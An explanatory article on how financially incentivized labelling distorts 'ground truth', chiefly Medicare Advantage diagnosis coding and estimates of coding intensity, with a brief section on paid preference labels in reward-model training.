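# What models learn when ground-truth labels were produced under financial incentives

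## How can payment change what a label says?

Most machine-learning models in everyday use learn from examples that people have labeled. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, "spam" for an email, or "the second reply is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on other labeled examples and count how often its outputs match those labels. Practitioners call the labels "ground truth", although each one records what a person reported.

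A heart failure label should record the true condition, meaning whether the patient has heart failure. A doctor examines the patient, forms an opinion and writes a note. The doctor or a professional coder turns the note into a diagnosis code, and an insurer passes the code on. Some years later, a researcher downloads a file in which a column headed "heart failure" contains a 1 or a 0 for each patient. This entry is the reported label, and it may be 1 for a patient without heart failure or 0 for a patient who has it.

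A model trained on this column estimates the chance that somebody reported heart failure for a given kind of patient. This equals the chance that the patient has heart failure only where reporting is accurate. Testing the model on more rows of the same file won't reveal a difference between the two, because the test labels passed through the same people as the training labels.

A reported label is incentivized when its author's income depends on what the label says or on how the author produced it. The best-measured case is Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays most doctors for each service they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private plans a fixed sum per member and raises the sum when the plan reports more diagnoses. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC,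 the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, 55 percent of eligible people were in private plans in 2025, and payments to the plans will reach about $615 billion in 2026.

### Four ways that pay changes labels

Most obviously, payment can lead to false reports. For example, an insurer that earns more for members with heart failure might report it for a member whose records show only swollen ankles. This is usually called upcoding, which means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition supports, for higher payment. The false-report rate, α(x), is the chance that a case with features x gets the label when it lacks the true condition. This rate may differ between old and young patients, or between insurers.

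Pay can also make people search harder for real cases. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from a health-policy research organization, describes two methods private plans use. One is the health risk assessment, a questionnaire whose findings a plan may report even if nobody treats the condition that year. The other is the chart review, in which the insurer searches existing medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for diagnoses to add. The American Action Forum's *Primer*, from a Washington think tank, adds that plans train doctors in documentation, hire vendors to look for missing diagnoses and write contracts that encourage fuller coding.

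A diagnosis found this way may be correct, but it can still make patients harder to compare. Two people with the same mild kidney disease can carry different labels because only one belongs to a plan that looked for the disease. Health economists use the term "coding intensity" for how many diagnoses are recorded for comparable patients, whether or not the extra ones are false. Coding intensity is higher in private plans, and MedPAC names both fuller documentation and fraudulent data among the causes. It adds that separating all the causes is "in many cases not possible, given available data".

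Sometimes pay changes the thing being measured, and the label records the change accurately. From 2000 to 2003, for example, Medicare's payment formula for private plans counted only the main diagnosis from a hospital stay. *Report to Congress* (2024), by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, acknowledges that a plan that kept patients out of hospital through good outpatient care could appear to have healthier members and lose money as a result. Such a rule gives plans less reason to prevent admissions. Any extra admissions would be real and correctly labeled, but a given number of admissions would now go with less illness than before. Partly for this reason, the current formula leaves out categories defined entirely by a procedure or a piece of equipment. CMS wants to pay for medical problems patients had rather than services someone chose to offer.

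Lastly, pay can reward saved effort. A person who earns the same whatever the label says has no motive to lie, but may have a motive to stop early. Traditional Medicare is a mild example. KFF explains that doctors there need only supply the codes that support the service they are billing for. A doctor who treats a diabetic's injured knee can leave the diabetes off the claim and receive the same fee, so the diabetes label is 0 when it should be 1. The records of traditional Medicare, the usual benchmark for private plans, are therefore an imperfect guide to who is ill. Someone who labels data for a fixed fee per item has the same motive, because they can finish sooner by skimming.

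Researchers who use imperfect labels often hope that the errors are random, because random errors are fairly harmless. Suppose that 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have a disease, and that a clerk flips one label in a hundred at random. The reported rates become 20.6 and 10.8 percent. A still looks sicker than B, and a large enough sample will show it clearly. Now suppose the clerk makes no mistakes, but group B's insurer adds the diagnosis to one in eight of its healthy members. Group B's reported rate rises to about 21 percent, so B now looks sicker than A, and collecting more data only makes the wrong ordering seem more certain.

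Unlike the careless clerk's mistakes, the distortions from all four mechanisms follow patterns that a model can learn. False reports are concentrated in the diagnoses that pay and among the insurers willing to make them. Harder searching uncovers cases only where a search is profitable. Saved effort produces mistakes mainly on the items that need time and thought. Real changes may leave every individual label correct but shift what the labels indicate.

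### How Medicare Advantage turns diagnoses into money

Medicare began paying plans by diagnosis to fix an older problem. A plan that receives the same sum for every member does best by enrolling healthy people. Until 2000, Medicare adjusted its payments for little more than age and sex. CMS reports that this explained about 1 percent of the variation in spending between individuals and gave plans nothing extra for sicker people of the same age. The current formula explains between 12 and 19 percent, depending on the group of patients. That is still modest for any one person, but the formula is meant to be accurate for large groups. Diagnoses made the improvement possible, and removing them would bring back the incentive to enroll healthy people.

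The calculation begins with diagnosis codes from hospitals, doctors and similar clinicians. A code counts only if it comes from a face-to-face visit and is supported by the medical record. CMS sorts the roughly 74,000 codes of the American classification into 266 groups of related illnesses. Only 115 of these groups, called payment categories, raise the payment for a member. About one code in ten leads to a payment category, because CMS excludes symptoms, minor injuries, illnesses that pass quickly and conditions such as osteoarthritis, which doctors have wide discretion over whether to record. The designers were plainly aware that payment influences coding. One of their stated principles is that the system should not reward a mere increase in the number of codes, so a second code for the same illness does not raise the payment again.

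Each payment category has a weight, which CMS estimates from traditional Medicare records. A regression finds how much more people with a given category cost in the following year than otherwise similar people without it. Dividing this amount by average spending gives the weight. For diabetes without complications, the extra spending is $1,727, which divided by the national average of $10,402 gives a weight of 0.166 (Johnson 2026, *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment*, a presentation to MedPAC's commissioners). A person's risk score is the sum of the weights for their categories and a weight for their age and sex. A score of 1.0 means average expected spending.

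CMS illustrates the whole path with an invented man of 74 who is also on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. He has eight diagnosis codes, which yield three payment categories:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.626 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 |
| Heart failure (two codes, counted once) | 0.406 |
| Heart attack | 0.493 |
| Extra for having both diabetes and heart failure | 0.183 |
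| Unstable angina (the heart attack overrides it) | 0 |
| Cough, bruised hand, sprained wrist | 0 |
| **Risk score** | **1.894** |

His predicted spending is $19,703, or 1.894 times the average. Diagnoses from one year determine the predicted spending and payment for the next, so a chronic illness that nobody records in 2025 adds nothing to the plan's payment in 2026, even though the patient still has it.

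This formula uses diagnosis codes as inputs to predict spending. The codes become labels when someone trains a different model on the same records, such as one that estimates who has heart failure or will develop it.

The weights used to pay private plans depend on how doctors in traditional Medicare record diagnoses. CMS fitted the current weights to diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, and its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) keeps them for another year. If those doctors tend to record a disease only when it needs treatment, its weight reflects the cost of patients who needed treatment. A private plan that also finds and reports the mild cases is paid at the same weight for each of them, so it can be overpaid even if every diagnosis it reports is true.

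Congress has responded by requiring CMS to reduce private plans' risk scores to account for differences in coding. The requirement is in the U.S. Code's *Payments to Medicare+Choice organizations*, which uses an old name for Medicare Advantage. Since 2019 the reduction has had to be at least 5.9 percent, and it must continue until CMS bases its formula on the private plans' own data on diagnoses, costs and use of care. MedPAC notes that CMS may exceed this minimum but has never done so, and CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the reduction at 5.9 percent. The reduction is the same for every plan, however heavily it codes.

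### What one diagnosis is worth

KFF calculates the payment for an example patient, Mr. Smith, who is 73, lives at home and was treated last year for type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His plan gets $12,000 a year for an average member. If the plan codes him as traditional Medicare would, his weights add up to 1.034. (The separate weights printed in the brief add up to 1.010. They would add up to 1.034 if the heart-failure weight were 0.360 instead of the printed 0.336. The results that follow depend on 1.034.) A chart review then shows that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which has a weight of 0.186.

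Before calculating the payment, CMS divides these sums by a normalization factor, 1.067 in 2026, to keep the average score in traditional Medicare at 1.0 from year to year. It then takes off the 5.9 percent.

| | Coded as in traditional Medicare | Morbid obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Divided by 1.067 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| After the 5.9% reduction | 0.912 | 1.076 |
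| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

One more diagnosis raises the payment to the plan by $1,968 a year, or 18 percent. Mr. Smith's health and the care he received last year are the same in both columns.

The added label in this example is true because he meets the definition, and the plan found the diagnosis by searching harder. If the plan had invented the diagnosis, every number in the table would be the same, so no one could tell from the payment records alone which had happened.

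The table also shows that the 5.9 percent reduction is crude. It costs the plan that codes Mr. Smith lightly about $686, even though that plan has done nothing that needs correcting. The plan could recover the money by adding diagnoses with a combined weight of about 0.065, and morbid obesity alone has almost three times that weight. A uniform cut therefore lowers the total bill but leaves each plan with just as clear a reason to find another diagnosis.

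KFF's arithmetic simplifies the real system, in which plans bid. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) sets out the full procedure. Each county has a benchmark, between 95 and 115 percent of what traditional Medicare expects to spend there on an average person, before any bonus for quality. A plan states what it would charge to provide the standard benefits. If its bid is below the benchmark, as is nearly always the case, the plan also receives a rebate of 50, 65 or 70 percent of the difference, depending on its quality rating, and must spend this on extras such as dental care or lower premiums. Johnson writes the payment as

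payment = bid + rebate share × (risk score × benchmark − bid)

and gives an example with a bid of $900 a month, a benchmark of $1,000 and a rebate share of 65 percent. The plan's risk score is 1.100, which the 5.9 percent reduction lowers to 1.035. The payment is $900 plus 65 percent of $135, or about $988. Without the reduction it would have been $1,030. With the bid held at $900, every additional $100 that diagnoses add to the risk-adjusted benchmark brings the plan $65. A diagnosis may therefore earn a plan less than the Mr. Smith example implies, but it still earns something, and the money pays for benefits that attract new members.

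### From preference labels to a trained assistant

Developers of AI assistants also pay for preference labels. An annotator, a person paid to label, rank or grade training data, reads a request and two answers written by a model, and marks the better one. The label is correct if the marked answer really is better, for example more accurate or more useful. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard method predicts that the annotator will choose answer A over answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If annotators tend to mark the longer answer, for whatever reason, longer answers will get higher scores.

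The reward model then scores the assistant's answers to far more requests than the annotators judged. An algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now combine it with other methods, such as automatic checks on mathematics and code. Since no person reads most of the answers that the reward model scores, an error in the preference labels can shape the assistant's behavior on requests that no annotator saw. Firms that employ annotators, often paying by the hour or by the task, check their work by mixing in hidden test items with known answers. These tests work well where an answer can be known. An auditor who doubts a diagnosis can at least check the patient's chart, but for an annotator's choice between two pieces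 of advice, there may be nothing to consult except another annotator.

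## How much extra diagnosis coding do payments produce?

Some of the earliest careful evidence comes from hospitals. Traditional Medicare pays a fixed sum for each hospital stay, based on the group the patient's diagnoses fall into. A hospital earns more if it records a severe lung infection instead of simple pneumonia. *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) found that for-profit hospitals moved further toward the better-paid respiratory diagnoses than nonprofit hospitals did.

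Comparing hospitals by ownership can't by itself rule out that for-profit hospitals treat different patients. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, avoided much of this problem by studying a change in what Medicare paid for particular diagnoses. A price change doesn't alter which illnesses people get, so a jump in the codes that now pay more suggests that hospitals changed how they code. Dafny found that hospitals shifted patients into the diagnoses whose prices had risen.

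Private plans are harder to study because people choose them. An insurer whose members have high risk scores may code heavily, or it may have attracted sick people. Every estimate of coding intensity in Medicare Advantage depends on a method for separating these two explanations, and estimates differ partly because studies use different methods.

### Using whole counties to separate coding from health

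Geruso and Layton, in *Upcoding* (working paper 2015, revised 2018, published 2020), found a way to measure extra coding without knowing how healthy any individual was. They looked at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whatever their type of coverage.

In a hypothetical county, 100 people are on Medicare, all in the traditional program. Half have a risk score of 0.5 and half have 1.5, so the county's average is 1.0. Ten of the healthier people then join a private plan. The plan's members average 0.5, while those who stayed in the traditional program average about 1.06. The two groups' averages differ widely, but the county's average is still 1.0 because the same 100 people live there. If the plan then records enough extra diagnoses to add 0.064 to each member's score, the county's average rises to 1.0064, and since nobody's health has changed, the increase can only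 come from coding.

In symbols, the county's average score is

average score = h + ρ × θ

where h is what the average would be if everyone had traditional coding, θ is the share of people in private plans, and ρ is the amount that private coding adds to a person's score. If θ changes and h stays the same, the slope of the line gives ρ. It doesn't matter whether healthy or sick people moved. (If private coding adds more for some people than for others, the slope gives the average for those who moved.)

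The method requires large changes in θ, which occurred after Medicare introduced a drug benefit in 2006 that only private insurers could offer. Many people chose a private plan that combined the drug benefit with their other coverage. The share of people in private plans doubled between 2005 and 2011, growing much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton followed 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011, comparing each county with itself over time and removing the changes that all counties shared. When the private share rose by 10 percentage points, the average score rose by 0.64 points the following year. Private coding therefore raised a member's score by about 6.4 percent. Including the effect after a second year raised the estimate to 8.7 percent.

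The weak point is the assumption that h stays the same. If private plans grew fastest where people were becoming sicker, the slope would mix coding with illness. The payment rules provide a good test of this because scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses. Someone who joins a private plan in January keeps a score based on coding in traditional Medicare until the following January. An effect of coding should therefore appear a year late, whereas worsening health could raise scores at any time. Geruso and Layton found almost no effect in the year people joined and a clear one in the year after. They also checked the part of the score that depends only on age and sex, the death rate among people over 65, and the number of new cancers in an independent registry covering about a quarter of that age group. None of these changed with private enrollment. Real illness would also have had to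 rise implausibly fast to produce the result, since a 6.4 percent increase in scores is equivalent to 39 percent of people on Medicare becoming diabetic.

The effect was much larger where the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same organization. Plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups produced scores about 16 percent higher than traditional Medicare would have given the same people, compared with about 6 percent for other plans. These figures are the source of the study's often-quoted range of 6 to 16 percent. Geruso and Layton argue that an insurer needs some influence over its doctors because the insurer earns the money but the doctor writes the code. They caution that plans owned by providers may differ in other ways too. Whether a plan was for-profit made no significant difference, in contrast to the hospital results.

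A separate check used insurance records from Massachusetts to follow people through their 65th birthdays. About 10,300 joined a private Medicare plan, and 34,900 chose traditional Medicare with a supplementary policy. While both groups still had employer or other commercial insurance, their risk scores moved in parallel. After 65, scores rose 4.7 to 5.8 percent more in the private plans than in traditional Medicare, and the gap reached about 10 percent after three years. The agreement with the county results is encouraging, but the sample covers only newly retired people in one state, so the figure for 85-year-olds remains uncertain.

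Geruso and Layton call the whole difference "upcoding", but what they measure is coding intensity, correct diagnoses included.

### MedPAC's current estimate

MedPAC (2023) uses a simpler comparison of four national averages, which it can repeat every year. Two are the actual risk scores in private plans and in traditional Medicare. The other two are the scores each population would have if the formula used only demographic facts (age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether the person lives in an institution). Suppose actual scores are 20 percent higher in private plans, and demographic scores are 5 percent higher because private members are a little older or poorer. Dividing 1.20 by 1.05 gives 1.14, so MedPAC would estimate coding intensity at 14 percent.

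This is in fact the result for 2024, the latest year with data. In its March 2026 report, MedPAC gives these figures:

| Year | Private scores above comparable traditional scores | After the 5.9% legal reduction | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

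The decline is mostly due to a revised payment formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, that pays less or nothing for many diagnoses that private plans record unusually often. (KFF gives $28 billion as the 2026 figure, but that is MedPAC's figure for 2025.) The $22 billion does not include another $57 billion that MedPAC attributes to favorable selection in 2026, meaning that private plans attract people who would cost less than their risk scores predict, even under traditional coding.

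The 4 percent is sensitive to errors because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If private scores are 10 percent too high, the 5.9 percent reduction required by law lowers 1.10 to about 1.04. If they were 12 percent too high, more than 5 percent would remain, and the bill would be several billion dollars larger.

An error of this size is quite possible. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected coding intensity of 16 percent for 2025, and it now projects 12 percent. The revised formula lowered private scores more than MedPAC expected. MedPAC also reduced its assumption about how much coding intensity would otherwise grow, from 1.6 points a year to 0.7, based only on the change between 2023 and 2024. The 14 percent figure for 2024 is therefore more reliable than any in the last two rows of the table.

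### Do other methods find the same?

MedPAC assumes that people with the same demographic characteristics are, on average, equally ill in private and traditional Medicare. Its method overstates the effect of coding if private members are actually sicker, because it counts their extra illness as extra coding, and understates the effect if they are healthier. MedPAC reports that adding further characteristics to the comparison changed its overall estimates very little, but no list of characteristics can capture everything about a person's health. Several research teams have estimated the effect without relying on this assumption.

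One alternative is to use deaths, which insurers have little scope to misreport. In *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, Curto and colleagues (2025) used death rates to infer how heavily insurers code under each plan contract. If the members of one contract die no more often than those of another but have much higher risk scores, the excess probably comes from coding. They found that private plans inflated scores by an average of 8.4 percent in 2014. But good care also prevents deaths, so a plan that keeps sick people alive could look like one that exaggerates their illnesses.

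Another approach follows people who switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan and compares their diagnoses before and after. MedPAC reports that Jacobs and Layton (2025) found that scores rose rapidly after people switched, and estimated coding intensity at 18.6 percent for 2021. This approach can't directly measure coding for people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible, because they have no traditional Medicare record to compare.

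A third design tracks when diagnoses appear in and disappear from patients' records. Diabetes is usually permanent, but its code disappears in any year when no one records it. Kronick and colleagues (2025), in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, studied 697 contracts from 193 insurers. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*, they used records from 2015 to 2021 to measure how much more often old diagnoses persisted and new ones appeared in private plans. In 2021 the average score in private plans was 1.26, about 18 percent higher than the 1.07 for a comparable group in traditional Medicare. Kronick and colleagues estimated the extra payments at $33 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $28 billion to $38.5 billion. They acknowledge that differences in health between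 the two populations may have affected the result.

| Source | Period | How it separates coding from health | Extra coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geruso and Layton | 2006–2011 | County averages as private enrollment grows | 6.4%, then 8.7% |
| Curto and colleagues | 2014 | Death rates in each contract | 8.4% |
| Jacobs and Layton | 2021 | People who switch to private plans | 18.6% |
| Kronick and colleagues | 2021 | Persistence and new appearance of diagnoses | About 18% |
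| MedPAC | 2021 | Age, sex, Medicaid and institutional status | About 13% |
| MedPAC | 2024 | The same | 14% |

All of these figures are from before the legal reduction. They differ partly because they cover different years. Research that MedPAC reviews found that private scores grew roughly 1 percent a year more than traditional scores between 2008 and 2015, so a study of 2010 and a study of 2021 should give different answers. One of the studies MedPAC reviews, by Jacobs and Kronick (2018), accounted for health using prescriptions, which are harder to inflate because someone has to supply the drug.

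Estimates differ even for the same year. For 2021, the higher estimate of 18 percent is well above MedPAC's 13 percent, although MedPAC describes the other recent estimates as slightly larger than its own. MedPAC puts extra payments that year at $21 billion after the legal reduction. Its treatment of new members probably explains part of the gap. Their scores don't yet depend on diagnoses, so MedPAC counts them as having no extra coding, which lowers its average. The designs that don't rely on MedPAC's assumption give no sign that its estimates are too high and, if anything, suggest they are on the low side.

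The comparisons so far set private plans against traditional Medicare, which differ in many ways besides payment. The evidence would be more convincing if the effect also grew with the strength of the incentive. Carlin and colleagues (2024), in *The mechanics of risk adjustment and incentives for coding intensity in Medicare*, compared people in ordinary traditional Medicare, people in traditional Medicare whose doctors belonged to accountable care organizations, and members of private plans. Accountable care organizations can earn a share of any savings against a spending target that takes patients' diagnoses into account. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist (2024), health risk assessments added 0.9 percent to the average score in ordinary traditional Medicare, 1.2 percent in the accountable care group and 3.6 percent in private plans.

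We would expect this ordering if payment drives coding. The step up to private plans is probably large because they have a stronger motive and can also arrange home visits to carry out the assessments. When Carlin and colleagues included chart reviews, the total addition in private plans was 9.8 percent in a matched group of members.

### The dispute with CMS officials

In January 2026, Albanese and colleagues, including Chris Klomp, a senior official at CMS, published a much smaller estimate. They estimated that, after the legal reduction, extra coding raised private plans' scores by only 1.5 to 2 percent. Insurers' advocates took this as a refutation of MedPAC. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for private plans, Buck (2026) compared the new figure with MedPAC's previous estimate of 10 percent and concluded that coding intensity was "in reality much smaller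 than MedPAC represents".

The two figures answer different questions. As Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, explain, Albanese and colleagues took diagnoses from 2022 and calculated what the scores would have been if the revised payment formula had already applied. It didn't apply until 2024. Under the formula actually in force in 2022, the officials' estimate was 10 percent, the same as MedPAC's. Lieberman and Ginsburg, writing in the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), add that both teams used MedPAC's demographic method. (Ginsburg was a member of MedPAC until 2022.)

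That leaves the gap between the officials' 1.5 to 2 percent and MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026, both under the revised formula. KFF attributes it to the four years between the estimates, since coding intensity tends to grow. The figures before the legal reduction support this explanation. If 1.5 to 2 percent remained after the reduction, private scores would have been about 8 percent too high before it. *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year* (Johnson, 2026) found 9 percent for 2024 under the revised formula, and MedPAC projects 10 percent for 2026. These figures imply growth of about half a percentage point a year, slightly less than MedPAC saw under the old formula.

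It is uncertain how insurers will respond to the revised formula. Albanese and colleagues assumed that insurers would record the same diagnoses as they had under the old one. Adler and colleagues think this probably overstates how much the revision will achieve, because insurers can redirect their efforts toward the diagnoses that still pay. MedPAC's projection adds the growth rate from the old formula and also makes no explicit allowance for a change in insurers' strategy. Johnson's result covers only the first year, when insurers had had little time to adapt.

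CMS officials and MedPAC used the same method, so their agreement about 2022 doesn't show that the method is right. Some of the industry's criticism concerns the method. Lieberman and Ginsburg describe a study by Inovalon, a health-data company, with support from AHIP, the insurers' main association. Inovalon compared 10,287 people who joined private plans at 65 with similar people in traditional Medicare and concluded that private plans attract costlier members. If this were true of all members, some of what MedPAC counts as coding would be real illness. But the sample consists of recent retirees with continuous earlier insurance, a small and atypical part of the 35 million people in private plans. In the Massachusetts records that Geruso and Layton used, people who later chose private plans had lower risk scores before 65 than those who chose traditional Medicare with a supplement.

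In *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), AHIP reads CMS's decision to keep the reduction at the legal minimum as a sign that CMS disagreed with MedPAC. The CMS officials' own study makes this hard to sustain, because CMS also kept to the minimum in 2022, a year for which the officials now accept that 10 percent of extra coding remained uncorrected.

The argument has continued. In September 2026, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, had defended the commission's analysis to an audience of insurers.

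### Differences between insurers

Few plans are close to the national average of 14 percent. MedPAC estimates that in 2024, coding at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. Eight insurers of various sizes averaged more than 20 percent above. About half of all insurers, with 16 percent of members, coded so lightly that the payment reduction required by law cost them more than their extra coding brought in.

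Estimates from other methods also vary widely. For 2014, Curto and colleagues estimated inflation of 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers and 1.1 to 22.2 percent among the 20 largest contracts. Kronick and colleagues calculated that coding raised the average score in 2021 by 0.28 at UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, compared with 0.19 across all private plans. UnitedHealth received $13.9 billion of the $33 billion in extra payments, or 42 percent. Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more than traditional Medicare.

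Kaiser complicates the finding about plans that own their providers, because its doctors work closely with its insurance arm. Close ties seem to enable an insurer to raise its scores but don't guarantee that it will. On average, though, closer ties do go with heavier coding, and Curto and colleagues also found heavier coding in plans owned by providers. MedPAC describes a study by Meyers and colleagues (2025) of doctors who joined corporate primary-care practices. The risk scores of these doctors' private-plan patients had risen by 25 percent two years after the doctor joined, and by 35 percent after five years. The patients used no more care than before, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

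Insurers without such ties can buy some of the same influence. Some send doctors a form listing diagnoses a patient might have and pay them to complete it, or pay a set amount for each code. However, much of the variation between plans comes from two practices that insurers organize themselves, chart reviews and health risk assessments. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that funded the study by Kronick and colleagues, notes in a letter to CMS that MedPAC has traced about half of all coding intensity to these practices.

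Heavy coding can also help an insurer grow. MedPAC gives an example of two plans with the same members, the same quality rating and the same costs of $900 a month. The first plan's diagnoses give an average score of 0.97, and the second reaches 1.03 by coding more. Under the payment rules, the first plan has $15 a month per member to spend on extra benefits and the second has $52. Someone choosing between them would see better dental coverage in the second. Over time, a larger share of Medicare's records may come from the insurers that code most.

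### Which diagnoses account for the difference?

All these studies measure coding intensity as an amount of money, since a risk score weights each diagnosis by its price. Johnson calculated 2024 scores from the same set of 2023 diagnoses under both formulas. Private scores were 18 percent too high under the old formula and 9 percent too high under the revised one. A model trained on those records would have the same labels in either case, so the fall in MedPAC's headline figure doesn't mean that the labels from those years have become more comparable.

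The gap in reporting between private plans and traditional Medicare varies by diagnosis. Kronick and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, found that private plans report obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare does, and moderate (stage 3) chronic kidney disease 56 percent more often. MedPAC's own analysis found that the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts reported angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) 2.5 times as often for people of the same age, sex and Medicaid status. CMS has since stopped paying for angina.

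MedPAC found that private plans report diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare does, but report diabetes with complications far more often. Among the heaviest-coding contracts, diabetes with acute complications was twice as common. The payment formula at the time paid more for diabetes with complications. A label for complicated diabetes would reflect all of this shift, most of which a count of everyone with diabetes would miss.

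## Can false diagnosis codes be told apart from real ones?

Private plans report obesity almost twice as often as traditional Medicare does, but that difference alone can't show how many of the extra codes are false. The plans' members may be heavier, or doctors in traditional Medicare may leave obesity off their claims. Suppose that traditional Medicare records some disease in 16 percent of its patients and a private plan records it in 22 percent. Very different situations could produce these figures:

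| Situation | True rate in traditional Medicare | True rate in the plan | False codes per 100 plan members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's members are sicker | 16% | 22% | 0 |
| Traditional Medicare misses cases | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| The plan upcodes | 16% | 16% | 6 |
| Some of each | 18% | 19% | 3 |

Traditional Medicare may miss some real cases. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) describes this under-recording as a known problem that inflates measured differences between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. Insurers also say that their care improves some members' health as well as uncovering more illness, as *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports.

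### Checking codes against medical records

The most direct evidence is in the patient's chart. CMS's Risk Adjustment Data Validation program looks for diagnoses that plans reported for payment but that medical records don't support. The inspector general of the federal health department also audits plans, and found that HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs (Pifer Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026). The overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years.

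Two months earlier, Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*, reported UnitedHealth's statement that an outside review of HouseCalls, its home-visit program, had found support in patients' medical records for almost 97 percent of the diagnoses made. This result is much more favorable, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different sets of diagnoses. It also matters that the favorable figure comes from the company under suspicion.

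Auditing is slow and expensive. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, put federal spending on audits at $100.7 million in 2023. In January 2026, CMS told plans it expected to start auditing 2020 payments by February, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Those payments depended on diagnoses from 2019, so auditors would be reviewing charts about seven years old. CMS also said it still planned to buy an AI tool to help its human coders. The law firm Proskauer describes CMS as working through a backlog of audits while defending its basic approach against challenges.

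CMS now wants to recover much more. On November 16, 2026, it proposed changes to its audits that it expects would recover about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The changes are not final, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. They are part of a broader proposed rule that would also make it easier for CMS to expel from Medicare providers it suspects of fraud, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026).

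The $9 billion and MedPAC's $33 billion in extra payments for 2024 measure different things, so their ratio, about a quarter, is not the share of extra coding that is false. MedPAC's figure is an excess over traditional Medicare and includes payments for correct diagnoses. An audit would count any unsupported code, including the kind of mistake that doctors in traditional Medicare also make.

An audit checks whether the patient's record supports a code, which doesn't always match whether the patient has the disease. An unfounded diagnosis will pass if the doctor wrote it in the chart, and a correct code for kidney disease will fail if the doctor documented the disease badly. Auditors can settle most disputes about obesity from height and weight, but when they review a diagnosis of angina, they depend largely on the doctor's account of the patient's chest pain.

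### Ranking insurers by their willingness to game

Since auditors can't read every chart, it would help to know which insurers to check first. Chang and colleagues propose a way to rank them. They suppose that an insurer chooses the share of its members, d, for whom it reports a diagnosis. It chooses d to maximize

payment(d) − λ × cost(d − d\*)

where d\* is the share who truly have the condition. The cost term stands for the trouble of producing supporting evidence and the risk of a penalty, and it rises ever more steeply as reporting moves above the truth. The number λ measures how much weight an insurer gives to that cost. An insurer with a low λ games readily, and one with a very high λ reports close to the truth.

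Chang and colleagues illustrate the model with an insurer that reports a rate d when the true rate is d\*. It receives a payment of d and bears a cost of λ(d − d\*)². Raising d slightly adds 1 per unit to the payment and 2λ(d − d\*) per unit to the cost. The insurer stops where the two are equal, so it reports a rate 1/(2λ) above the true one.

Nobody outside the insurer knows d\*. Consider a plan that reports a disease in 10 percent of its members. If the true rate is 9 percent, λ must be 50. If the true rate is 5 percent, λ is 10, and if no member has the disease, λ is 5. An auditor who sees only the 10 percent can conclude only that λ is at least 5. Chang and colleagues prove that, in general, the reported rate gives a lower limit for λ, reached when every code is false, but no upper limit.

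Using the lower limit to rank insurers can put them in the wrong order, as their example shows:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 5% | 12% |
| Excess, 1/(2λ) | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit for λ | 5 | 3.66 |

Plan 1 adds three times as many false codes per member. But Plan 2 has sicker members and reports a higher rate, so its lower limit is smaller. An auditor relying on these limits would investigate Plan 2 first.

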